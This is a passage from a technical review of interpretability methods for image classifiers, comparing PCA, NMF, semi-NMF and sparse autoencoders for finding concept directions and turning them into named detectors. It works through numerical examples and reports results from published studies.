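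The requirement that components be perpendicular matters most for similar concepts. If the directions for dog fur and cat fur are 40 degrees apart, PCA cannot return both. PCA can also fail to return concept directions that are nearly perpendicular. The eye and wheel directions are 84 degrees apart, but PCA returned their sum and difference instead, because it finds the directions of greatest variance and the patches varied most between the two groups.

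Subtracting the mean does not cause this problem. Applying SVD directly to the uncentred patches gives the same two directions in the opposite order, with (3, 2, 3) accounting for 55 per cent of the total sum of squares and (1, 0, −1) for 45 per cent.

Negative entries in a component are sometimes useful. Suppose one group of patches has the embedding (2, 2, 2) and a second group, in which some concept is present, has (3, 1, 2). The concept raises the first channel and lowers the second, and PCA returns this change as the component (1, −1, 0). NMF cannot, because its components have no negative entries. It needs two components to fit both embeddings exactly, and these may be the embeddings themselves, which describe the states with and without the concept rather than the change between them. The underlying concept directions can therefore have negative entries even when all activations are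 positive, as Doumanoglou and colleagues illustrate with synthetic data.

### When NMF has several answers

The eye and wheel example was easy for NMF because each concept leaves one channel silent. Change the concepts to (3, 1, 1) for eye and (1, 1, 3) for wheel, so that every channel responds to both, and let the patches be these two vectors and their doubles. At rank 2, NMF can rebuild the data with the concepts. It can also use the components (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4):

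(3, 1, 1) = 0.75 × (4, 1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1, 4)

(1, 1, 3) = 0.25 × (4, 1, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 1, 4)

Both solutions have zero error, as does every pair (4 − t, 1, t) and (t, 1, 4 − t) with t between 0 and 1. Running the algorithm from many starts and keeping the result with the lowest error doesn't help choose between them, because their errors are equal. Different starts can still reveal the problem, because two runs with equal error but clearly different components show that the data do not determine the answer.

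Geometry explains the difference between the two examples. Rocchi and colleagues call the set of all non-negative combinations of the components a concept cone. NMF must find a cone that contains all the patch embeddings and whose edges have no negative entries. With the original concepts, the embeddings reach the boundary of the non-negative region, so within their plane the edges of the cone must lie on that boundary. With (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), there is a gap between the embeddings and the boundary, and the edges can lie anywhere in it.

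The invertible matrix M that makes unconstrained factorisations ambiguous can still change the components of NMF, as long as UM and M⁻¹V are both non-negative. A matrix M that only reorders and rescales the components always qualifies and is harmless. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2016) studies when other choices of M exist. These can produce components with different interpretations. For example, an analyst who obtained (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) would conclude that every eye is one quarter wheel.

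*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorisation identifiable if every optimal solution equals the true one up to order and scale. Separability is one assumption that guarantees this. For image patches, it means that each concept has at least one patch that shows only that concept. The changed example meets this assumption, since (3, 1, 1) is a patch. Plain NMF still fails there because it doesn't use the assumption. Separable NMF uses it by choosing its components from the rows of A.

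The successive projection algorithm makes that choice quickly. It picks the longest row, removes that row's direction from all the rows, and repeats until it has k components. In the changed example it selects the strong eye and the strong wheel, recovering both concepts. *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes separable NMF as the only NMF model its authors know to be both identifiable and tractable. The successive projection algorithm is also guaranteed to work on noisy data.

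Whether patch embeddings are separable depends on the concept. Many patches show only sky, but a patch with an eye nearly always shows some of the face too. At a late layer, the embedding also includes information from around the patch. A varied image collection should help somewhat, because concepts that always appear together in one class may appear separately in another.

The usual alternative is to add a term to the objective that rewards sparsity, meaning many zeros, in either the coefficients or the components. In the changed example, rewarding zeros in the coefficients favours the true concepts, because with them each patch needs only one component. Rewarding zeros in the components favours the wrong concepts, (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4). Sparse coefficients are the more natural choice for concept discovery if a patch usually shows only a few concepts.

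*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) says NMF is interpretable because, unlike SVD, it can identify the true factors. That claim holds under conditions like these, which an analyst usually cannot verify for real activations. PCA has a unique answer in the changed example, but its components are (1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 2), again the difference and the sum of the concepts.

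### Networks with negative activations

NMF needs a non-negative matrix, which excludes the raw activations of some networks. The EfficientNet family uses the SiLU activation function instead of ReLU. *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) defines SiLU as x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. Its output is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative inputs, but in between it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore left NMF out of their tests on EfficientNet. However, Fel and colleagues report NMF results for EfficientNetV2, a later network in the same family, so SiLU does not always rule out NMF. An analyst can change either the activations or the method to deal with the negative values.

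The simplest change is to set negative activations to zero, as Mikriukov and colleagues do in their definition of NMF. For SiLU, this alters each entry by at most 0.28. In networks with large negative activations, it would discard much more.

Another option is to add a constant to every entry. Adding 0.28 makes SiLU outputs non-negative and preserves all the differences between patches, but a shift can make the factorisation less exact and no longer unique. For example, adding 1 to every entry of the original eye and wheel data gives the patches (4, 2, 1), (7, 3, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 7). Two components can no longer rebuild these exactly, because the constant vector (1, 1, 1) lies outside the plane of the two concepts. The shift also removes the zeros that made the original solution unique. PCA avoids both problems because it subtracts the mean, which removes any added constant.

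*LILA* (2026), a method for making language models smaller, applies NMF to weight matrices, which contain many negative entries. It tries three ways to make the entries non-negative, two of which would carry over directly to activations. One takes absolute values, which would make a strongly negative channel indistinguishable from a strongly positive one. The other puts the positive and negative parts in separate columns, which keeps the signs but doubles the matrix's width. Each component would then have a positive and a negative half, and subtracting the negative half from the positive half would turn it back into a direction in the original space.

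Semi-NMF changes the method instead of the data. It keeps U non-negative but allows any numbers in V:

minimise ‖A − UV‖² subject to U ≥ 0

In semi-NMF, concepts can still only add to a patch, but each concept may raise some channels and lower others. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses this method on language models, whose internal activations often have both signs. Its algorithm alternates between finding the best components for fixed coefficients, using an ordinary least squares formula, and improving the coefficients for fixed components, using a multiplicative update. For image models, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses NMF on ResNets, which have ReLU layers, and semi-NMF on vision transformers.

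*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that most work on neural activations has moved to semi-NMF because the preprocessing required for NMF may distort the structure of the activations. It adds that large-scale systematic comparisons remain limited. The objection to NMF does not apply to a convolutional network with ReLU, where no such preprocessing is needed.

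The extra freedom has a price that the eye and wheel example makes visible. NMF had a single solution for the original four patches. Semi-NMF can also rebuild them with the components (4, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 4), since

(3, 1, 0) = 0.8 × (4, 1, −1) + 0.2 × (−1, 1, 4)

Without a limit on negative entries, the cone can widen indefinitely, and identifying the concepts requires a further assumption, such as sparse coefficients. If clipping removes only small values, plain NMF on the clipped activations may well be better.

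### Choosing the rank

PCA components are nested, so the first ten of fifty components are the same ten that PCA returns at rank 10. An analyst can therefore compute them all once and decide later how many to keep. In the example, rank 1 gives (1, 0, −1), and rank 2 keeps that component and adds (3, 2, 3).

NMF components are not nested. At rank 1, the best non-negative component for the original patches is (3, 2, 3), a blend of eye and wheel. At rank 2, the separate eye and wheel concepts replace it. Zhang and colleagues observe the same behaviour in real activations, where NMF finds a new set of vectors whenever the rank increases. A label for component 7 at rank 20 therefore has no meaning at rank 25, and the components have to be labelled again.

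Trying several ranks also takes more computation with NMF than with PCA. Each update of U or V multiplies A by the other matrix, which takes N × C × k multiplications. For the sample of 512,000 patch embeddings with 2,048 channels, at rank 500, this is about 5 × 10¹¹ per update, or 10¹² per round, since each round updates both matrices. Computing the covariance matrix for PCA takes about 2 × 10¹² multiplications, as many as two rounds of NMF. NMF usually needs many rounds for each start and each rank.

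Gillis calls the choice of rank "rather tricky" and lists three common approaches: trial and error, expert knowledge about how many parts the data should have, and inspection of the singular values. The original patches have only two nonzero singular values, so two components are enough. Real activations contain noise and many weak patterns, so their singular values are more likely to decline gradually, which makes the cut-off a matter of judgement.

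For a classifier, the rank can be chosen by trial and error, using the network's output to compare candidates. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) runs NMF over a range of ranks, puts the approximated activations back into the network and records how the predictions change. The method was designed to detect networks that had memorised their training data, but the same curve shows the rank beyond which additional components barely affect the output. Zhang and colleagues likewise propose setting the rank by a required level of fidelity. In a class-agnostic analysis, this criterion has to cover all classes, and an average can hide a few classes whose concepts are missing. Fidelity also measures only how well the predictions are preserved, so a rank that scores well may still blend two concepts into one component.

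NMF has a trivial solution when the rank equals the number of channels, which is the top of the range. One can set V to the identity matrix and U to A, so that all the entries are non-negative and the error is zero. The components are then the natural basis, and we learn nothing from the factorisation. Doumanoglou and colleagues treat this solution as inevitable, so on ResNet-18, which has 512 channels, they report NMF at 384 and 448 components and use the individual channels at 512.

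However, the natural basis is not always the only exact solution. In terms of patches, Gillis's example consists of (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). At rank 3, the natural basis rebuilds them perfectly. So do the first three patches, since the fourth is half their sum. The error therefore can no longer distinguish the natural basis from anything more informative.

Ranks slightly below full rank have a similar problem. NMF can use the strongest k channels as its components and drop the rest, and its error is then only the sum of the squared activations in the dropped channels. If an eighth of the channels have activations near zero, a solution close to the natural basis has very low error at seven eighths of the full rank. PCA also reaches zero error at full rank, but its components are ordered by variance, and raising the rank adds new components without changing the earlier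 ones.

### When concept directions are recoverable

These examples leave open how often real concept directions meet the conditions that PCA or NMF needs. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, treat this as a question about the process that generated the images. They assume that K hidden factors, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, determine each image. They also assume that the embedding is e = Dz, where z is the list of factor values and D is an invertible K × K matrix. A method identifies the factors if its directions always return the entries of z, though possibly in a different order and on a different scale.

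PCA provably identifies the factors if they are uncorrelated, their variances are unequal, and the network encodes them along perpendicular vectors of equal length. If two of these factors had equal variance, any other pair of perpendicular directions in their plane would fit just as well, so PCA could not identify the correct pair.

The eye and wheel data violate all three conditions. The two directions are not quite perpendicular, their variances are equal, and the amounts of eye and wheel have a correlation of −0.82 because a patch that shows one never shows the other. This negative correlation is weaker in a large, mixed collection. If each concept is either present or absent, each appears in a fraction p of the patches, and the two never appear together, their correlation is −p / (1 − p). This is −1 when p is one half but only about −0.01 when p is 1 per cent. Other correlations remain,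 such as the one between cows and grass. Among hundreds of rare concepts, many are also likely to have nearly equal variances, so PCA can mix them.

Independent component analysis (ICA), a related method, looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent, a stronger property than being uncorrelated. The directions don't have to be perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues adapt a classic result to show that ICA identifies the factors if they are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. This guarantee doesn't apply to correlated concepts either.

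Two proposed criteria for handling correlated factors use the pixels instead of the statistics. Disjoint mechanism analysis searches for directions whose coefficients respond to separate regions of an image, such as a bird's wings and head. Independent mechanism analysis allows the regions to overlap but requires the pixel changes to be perpendicular and the relative sizes of the effects to vary between images. Without this variation, it could not distinguish dividing the sky into left and right halves from dividing it into upper and lower halves. Both criteria provably identify correlated factors if the encoder keeps all the factors in linear form and ignores every other change in the image.

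The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Leemann and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder, networks that compress images and rebuild them, on computer-drawn scenes with six factors, such as floor colour and object size. In each test they made two of the factors correlated. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely each direction matches a single factor. In all twelve combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair, PCA scored below the network's own axes, in one case 0.263 against 0.497. The comparison puts PCA at a disadvantage, because these autoencoders were trained to put one factor on each axis.

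Their test on a classifier, which is closer to the present subject, used the same kind of scenes, with eight classes and an embedding of six numbers. Without correlations, PCA scored 0.343, the natural basis 0.286 and ICA 0.652. At the strongest correlation they tested, PCA and the natural basis both scored 0.238, ICA 0.409 and disjoint mechanism analysis 0.435. No method came close to 1 once the factors were correlated. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds, the directions from disjoint mechanism analysis usually matched the birds' annotated attributes more closely than those from PCA or ICA. One of these directions ran from black birds to white birds.

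From these results, Leemann and colleagues conclude that PCA suits uncorrelated factors with perpendicular directions, and they consider perpendicular directions unlikely in practice. Their theorems do not cover NMF, whose guarantees depend on conditions such as separability. The theorems also assume that there are as many factors as embedding dimensions. If a layer represents more concepts than it has channels, as Fong and Vedaldi suspect, no invertible matrix D exists, and none of the four guarantees applies to the full set of concepts.

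## Choosing between PCA and NMF: fidelity, legibility and stability

PCA and NMF provably recover concepts only under conditions that real classifiers rarely meet, so the choice between them depends mostly on measurements. Researchers have measured how well the components preserve the classifier's predictions, whether people can tell what a component responds to, and whether a repeated analysis returns the same components. PCA preserves predictions best but does poorly on the other two measures. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from factorising one class at a time.

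### Measuring fidelity

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues split the classifier F at the chosen layer. The first part, E, turns an image into a feature map, and the second part, C, turns the feature map into class scores. Between the two they insert the factorisation, where R computes the coefficients and R′ rebuilds the patch embeddings from them. This gives an approximate classifier

F̂(i) = C(R′(R(E(i))))

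Its fidelity on a set of images is the share of predictions that stay the same:

fidelity = (number of images for which F̂ and F predict the same class) / (number of images)

This measure doesn't use true labels, so an unchanged wrong prediction counts as preserved. A change in score affects the measure only if it changes the predicted class. To capture smaller changes, Zhang and colleagues also compute a relative error, the sum of |F(i) − F̂(i)| over all images divided by the sum of |F(i)|, where F(i) is now the score of the true class.

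They applied both measures to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on CUB. They ran a separate factorisation for each class, with 5 to 50 components in steps of five. For the share of unchanged predictions, they considered only the top five classes as candidates. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF was close behind, but the gap widened as the number of components grew. K-means was worst, since it replaces each patch embedding with a single cluster centre.

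Zhang and colleagues note that NMF is at a disadvantage because it allows no negative numbers and has no equivalent of the mean that PCA adds back. The mean effectively gives PCA one extra vector, but that vector should matter more at rank 5 than at rank 50, so it can't explain a gap that widens with the rank. The constraint against negative numbers is the more likely cause, perhaps together with NMF algorithms' tendency to stop at suboptimal solutions.

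Because PCA adds the mean back, its reconstruction errors sum to zero over the patches used for fitting. If only average pooling and a linear layer follow, the reconstruction therefore preserves every class's average score over those images, at any rank. NMF can shift these averages up or down.

PCA also has the lowest squared reconstruction error at its rank, but this does not ensure the highest fidelity. With a linear final layer, the error in a class score is g · ē, where g is the class's weight vector and ē is the average reconstruction error over the image's patches. Suppose activations vary by 2 units along one direction, where each unit changes the score by 0.1, and by 0.2 units along a perpendicular direction, where each unit changes the score by 5. Dropping the first direction changes the score by 0.2, and dropping the second changes it by 1. PCA at rank 1 still keeps the first because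 it accounts for more variance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approximate classifier could replace the original where accurate explanations matter. The explanation would then exactly describe the model in use, but accuracy would be 2 to 5 per cent lower for PCA or NMF with at least 30 components. With a separate factorisation for each class, one must first decide which classes to consider for a new image. A shared set of components would remove that step, but the loss of accuracy could be different.

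### Adding the predictions to the NMF objective

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, modify NMF so that it preserves predictions directly. Let p be the class probabilities that the classifier computes from the original activations and q those it computes from the reconstruction. Their method solves

minimise ½‖A − UV‖² + λ KL(p‖q) subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c), sums over the classes c. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. By Pinsker's inequality, Σ|p_c − q_c| is at most √(2 KL(p‖q)), so a small divergence limits how far any probability can move. The objective weights the divergence by λ and uses the classifier's predictions but no class labels.

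The new term depends on the classifier, so multiplicative updates no longer apply. Bhusal and colleagues instead use gradient descent and set negative entries to zero after each step. They initialize with NNDSVD, which derives non-negative matrices from the SVD.

They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT at rank 25 on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, one class at a time. The images, all of which the network had classified correctly, came from ten ImageNet classes, five classes of the COCO photograph collection, and four attributes of celebrity portraits, such as grey hair. With ResNet-34, every prediction stayed the same after reconstruction by FACE, but only 40 per cent did with CRAFT on COCO's "train" class. On ImageNet, the mean divergence for ResNet-34 was 0.220 with FACE, 0.240 with CRAFT and 0.359 with ICE. For MobileNetV2, it was 0.221, 0.400 and 0.469 respectively.

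ICE had the largest divergence in both cases but also the lowest reconstruction error, 0.296 against 0.497 for FACE on ResNet-34. This fits the argument that a reconstruction with low error does not necessarily preserve the model's predictions. However, ICE normally factorises single positions, while CRAFT and FACE factorise averaged crops, so the errors may not be strictly comparable.

Bhusal and colleagues also removed components one after another, starting with the most important, and averaged the resulting accuracy loss. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, this loss was 0.891 with FACE, 0.752 with CRAFT and 0.484 with ICE. A larger loss indicates that the predictions depended more on the components ranked as important.

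It is less clear that the divergence term caused these improvements. When Bhusal and colleagues varied its weight λ on ImageNet, the mean divergence was 0.302 both at 10⁻²⁵, which is practically no weight, and at 10⁻⁵, the value they chose for ImageNet and COCO. The small weights therefore had no visible effect. The divergence rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and to 1.744 at 10⁵. If the algorithm found the true minimum each time, giving the divergence more weight could never increase it, so with the large weights the algorithm must have stopped at poor solutions.

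The starting point made a much bigger difference. For the class "golf", replacing random starting matrices with NNDSVD reduced the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and the reconstruction error from 0.74 to 0.44. NNDSVD may therefore account for much of FACE's advantage over the older methods, and plain NMF can use it too. Still, the divergence term seems to have some effect, since replacing it with a squared difference between scores raised the final divergence from 0.220 to 0.315. On the portraits, where the network had only four classes, Bhusal and colleagues could use λ = 10⁵, and the divergence fell to 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT. They did not test whether people find the resulting components easier or harder to interpret.

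### Can people recognise the components?

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test for PCA, NMF and k-means. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 157 people completed the survey. Each person saw components from one method in one of three settings, so there were nine groups of about 17 people.

In each trial, a participant saw an image with one region highlighted and five candidate components from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. The participant picked the component that matched the highlighted region and described each candidate in one or two words. There were five practice images and fifteen test images. The components came from separate factorisations of 20 random classes at rank 10, and the candidates were the five with the highest weights for the class. The highlighted image was always among the top 10 per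 cent for its component, so the concept was unlikely to be absent.

The table shows the average accuracy and the p-value, corrected for multiple comparisons, for the difference between NMF and k-means. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20 per cent.

| Network and dataset | NMF | K-means | PCA | NMF vs k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | p = 0.159 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | p = 0.019 |
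| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | p = 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings, with p below 0.001 each time. It significantly beat k-means only on Inception-v3. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that NMF and k-means are equally legible. K-means beat PCA in both ResNet-50 settings but not significantly on Inception-v3 (p = 0.754), although the paper claims a general advantage.

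Participants did not seem to notice when they were wrong. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, their confidence was about the same for PCA components (78.3 per cent) as for NMF components (77.7 per cent), though they were only half as accurate with PCA. The agreement between their written descriptions was not significantly lower for PCA either. CUB was the only dataset on which both confidence and agreement were significantly lower for PCA. An analyst who labels PCA components alone may therefore feel sure of labels that fit poorly.

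Parts of the design may have made PCA look worse than it is. The example images were those with the highest coefficients, so participants saw only one end of each PCA component. A component's sign is arbitrary, and reversing it also reverses the component's weight for the class. Unless Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of the weights, chance therefore partly decided which PCA components were candidates. Also showing images with the lowest coefficients might have raised PCA's scores. But Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent, which probably helped PCA most because its groups were closest to that limit.

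Participants matched regions to example images, which is easier than saying what a component means. Even so, the gap of 37 percentage points on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is large, and its direction agrees with the earlier example, where PCA returned the sum and difference of eye and wheel.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and stability

In their 2023 benchmark, Fel and colleagues compared the same three methods without human participants. They used the second-to-last layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. They used 16,000 images per class, presumably including crops, because no ImageNet class has that many photographs.

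Fel and colleagues computed five measures. Relative error is the size of A − UV relative to the size of A. Sparsity in the table is the share of coefficients that are zero. For stability, they factorised different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the components from different subsets as closely as possible, and measured how much the matched components differed in direction. Distribution shift is the distance between the distributions of the original and reconstructed activations. Implausibility is based on how far each reconstructed embedding lies from its nearest real ones. Each cell gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

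| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distribution shift (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
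| Implausibility (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

PCA has the lowest error on every network, as the theory requires, but NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher. K-means is the sparsest and most stable. NMF alone ranks first in only one of the fifteen comparisons, the distribution shift on EfficientNetV2. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF because its error is always close to the lowest and it is much sparser and more stable than PCA. That preference is a judgement about which properties matter, and someone who needs only accurate reconstructions would still choose PCA.

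They also repeated the comparison at earlier blocks of ResNet-50 and found that the last block generally scored best on the measures, which supports the usual choice of layer.

PCA is probably unstable because some components have nearly equal variance, and a small change in the images can rotate two such components within the plane they span. The plane itself may barely move, which leaves fidelity unaffected, but the labels of the two components no longer apply. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, which would add to the measured instability if the comparison counted a component and its negative as different.

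Fel and colleagues included a sparse autoencoder only as an illustration, showing its three most important components for the class "rabbit". They did not score it on the five measures.

### Sparse autoencoders as a rival factorisation

The network that computes a sparse autoencoder's coefficients usually multiplies the embedding by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero. Training adjusts this network and the components together on small batches of data, so the full activation matrix never has to fit in memory.

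Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence from pooled data in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained autoencoders on activations from five networks, including ResNet-50, using all the ImageNet training images without separating the classes. Standardising the activations made some of them negative, so they replaced plain NMF with semi-NMF and convex NMF. Convex NMF builds each component as a weighted average of real embeddings.

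To measure stability, they ran each method four times on the same data with different random seeds. They then paired the components of two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. This average is 1 if the runs agree exactly. The table shows their results for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with 2,000 components and about 90 per cent of the coefficients at zero. R² is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains.

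| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, fixed number of nonzero coefficients (TopK) | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Autoencoder, learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Autoencoder, penalty on large coefficients | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The ordinary autoencoders reconstruct far better than the two NMF variants, but they find quite different components each time they are trained. Fel and colleagues interpret the TopK average of 0.54 to mean that roughly half the concepts return and the other half are new. It could equally mean that most return in altered form.

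The high stability of the NMF variants may also be partly due to similarity among their components. If many components of a run point in similar directions, each will have a close match in the next run almost regardless of what the method found. The same experiment suggests that many components did point in similar directions. Semi-NMF had a stable rank of 5.4, which for components of equal length means that a single direction accounts for about 19 per cent of their total squared length. The share for the TopK autoencoder was 0.7 per cent. Fel and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but with 2,000 components it could also indicate many near-duplicates.

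Their own method, the archetypal autoencoder, requires every component to be a weighted average of 32,000 k-means centres that summarise the data. The relaxed version, which allows a small deviation from this average, is about as stable as semi-NMF and reconstructs almost as well as the TopK autoencoder. Its stable rank is also low, at 5.9, so the same caution applies.

The stability table omits PCA, but a second test, with known answers, includes it. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of 2,000 collages, each showing four objects from a fixed list of 9 to 20. They gave each method as many components as there were objects. For each object, they then measured how accurately the best single component, with the best threshold, indicated whether the object was present. On ResNet-50, PCA reached 82.9 per cent, semi-NMF 83.3, the TopK autoencoder 81.5 and the archetypal autoencoder 96.3.

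Always answering "absent" would be right in 56 per cent of cases with nine objects and 80 per cent with twenty, so the first three methods found only part of the structure. PCA and semi-NMF performed almost equally on ResNet-50, but semi-NMF led by about three percentage points on the three other networks tested. The test used one averaged vector per image, and its collages were simpler than photographs.

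These results make an archetypal autoencoder a serious alternative for a large pooled analysis. They are weaker evidence against plain NMF on a ReLU network, which Fel and colleagues did not test. PCA and NMF can also be trained in batches, although Fel and colleagues list the lack of batch training as a disadvantage of the older methods. PCA needs only a running sum of covariances, and they trained their own NMF variants by gradient descent.

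### What should carry over to pooled data

The fidelity figures for ICE and FACE, the human study and the 2023 benchmark are all based on single-class factorisations. PCA's advantage in reconstruction error will carry over to factorisations of many classes, because it follows from a theorem that holds for any matrix. NMF should also stay sparse, since its exact zeros come from the non-negativity constraint. If anything, each patch should need a smaller share of the components when they cover a thousand classes.

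Fidelity values measured on a single class should not carry over to pooled data. Suppose PCA keeps no components and rebuilds every patch as the mean. If all the images show zebras, the classifier will probably still call the mean patch a zebra, so fidelity can be high even though the method has found no concepts. On pooled data, the mean patch leads to the same prediction for every image. If the original predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, fidelity is 0.1 per cent. So knowing that a rank of 25 preserves nearly all predictions within one class is little help in choosing the rank for a shared factorisation.

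PCA will probably keep its lead in fidelity because its error is lower. It may not, since it favours directions of high variance regardless of how strongly the classifier responds to them. FACE's objective would address this on pooled data without using labels, but Bhusal and colleagues attribute FACE's trouble with large λ to the difficulty of matching probabilities over many classes.

People will probably still find NMF components easier to recognise than PCA components, because PCA mixes concepts through positive and negative coefficients however the analyst chose the images. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because participants in the human study chose among five components of one class, whereas the example images for a shared component can come from many classes. That variety could make a common property such as fur more obvious, or it could make a mixed component more confusing.

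Stability depends on two opposing effects. For normally distributed data, sampling error typically rotates one PCA component towards another by an angle of about

√(v₁v₂ / N) / |v₁ − v₂|

in radians, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two components and N is the number of rows. With 1,000 rows and variances that differ by 10 per cent, the angle is about 17 degrees. With the 512,000 rows of the pooled sample described earlier, it is less than 1 degree. But a pooled analysis also asks for hundreds of components, whose variances are much closer together. If they differ by only 1 per cent, the angle is 8 degrees even with 512,000 rows, and at 0.1 per cent the data hardly determine the components at all. Patches from the same photograph resemble each other, so the real angles are probably larger. The leading PCA components should therefore be more stable on pooled data, and the later ones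 may not be.

No comparable formula is available for NMF, so an analyst has to test its stability directly. Random restarts can reveal multiple solutions, but repeating NMF from NNDSVD on the same data always gives the same result because the starting point is the same. A better test is to split the images into two halves, factorise each half and match the components by cosine similarity. Components without a close match are poor candidates for a label. In Bhusal and colleagues' test on "golf", components from different subsets had a stability of 0.84 with NNDSVD and 0.64 with random starts.

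An analyst studying a ReLU network can reasonably use NMF for the components people will inspect and PCA as a reference for fidelity. If NMF preserves far fewer predictions than PCA at the same rank, the analyst can try a better starting point or more components before labelling the components.

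## Turning components into named detectors and scoring them

A shared factorisation can return hundreds of components, too many to label comfortably by eye. An analyst can automate the naming by comparing each component with images in which people have outlined and labelled things. Each pixel is either inside or outside an outline, whereas PCA and NMF give each patch a graded value, so the analyst first has to apply a threshold to the graded values.

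### From graded scores to a mask

For each component, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute a score at every position of the feature map, for every image in the collection.
2. Enlarge each map of scores to the size of its image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between positions with weighted averages.
3. Set the threshold so that a fixed share of all pixels in the collection scores above it.
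4. Compare the pixels above the threshold, known as the mask, with the outlined regions.

The usual share is the top 0.5 per cent of patches. For 63,000 images with 7 × 7 positions each, that is about 15,000 of 3.1 million.

With PCA, a patch's score is the inner product of its embedding with the component. Subtracting the mean first shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it does not change which patches are in the top 0.5 per cent.

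With NMF, the inner product and the coefficient differ, so the analyst has to choose between them. In the eye and wheel example, the weak wheel (0, 1, 3) has an inner product of 1 with the eye component (3, 1, 0), although its eye coefficient is 0. A wheel ten times as strong, (0, 10, 30), has an inner product of 10 with the eye component, and so does the weak eye (3, 1, 0). No threshold on the inner product can therefore accept this eye and reject this wheel, but any threshold between 0 and 1 on the eye coefficient can.

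Coefficients take more work to compute, and no single direction gives a component's coefficient in every case. When both coefficients are positive, the eye coefficient is the activation's inner product with the decoding direction (10, 3, −1)/33, whose negative entry cancels the wheel's contribution to the shared second channel. When the wheel coefficient is zero, the decoding direction is (3, 1, 0)/10. Doumanoglou and colleagues note that NMF has no straightforward decoding directions. For PCA, they project activations onto the components, but for NMF they use the factors it returns, presumably the coefficients.

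### The end of a PCA component that the threshold discards

A threshold at the top of the range keeps only one end of a PCA component. In the eye and wheel example, a threshold of 0 on the first component, (1, 0, −1), gives a perfect eye detector, but both wheels fall below the threshold and get no detector.

Reversing the component's sign and setting a new threshold fixes this by producing a second detector. Doumanoglou and colleagues use only the top end, so their PCA detectors miss whatever the other end represents. NMF doesn't need a second detector because its lowest possible coefficient is zero, which means the component is absent.

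In this example, the two detectors would find every eye and every wheel, although (1, 0, −1) is the direction of neither concept. So a detector can be accurate even if the network doesn't represent the concept along the detector's direction.

### Naming by best match

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard procedure for naming individual channels, which works equally well for other directions. It also presented Broden, the collection of about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts that Fong and Vedaldi used.

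Broden, described in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), combines five older datasets. Its concepts are colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover whole images. A program assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel. Broden merges labels from different datasets so that each corresponds to an English word, and it omits labels with fewer than ten examples. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

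For each detector i and concept c, Network Dissection computes the intersection over union:

IoU(i, c) = Σₓ |Mᵢ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mᵢ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

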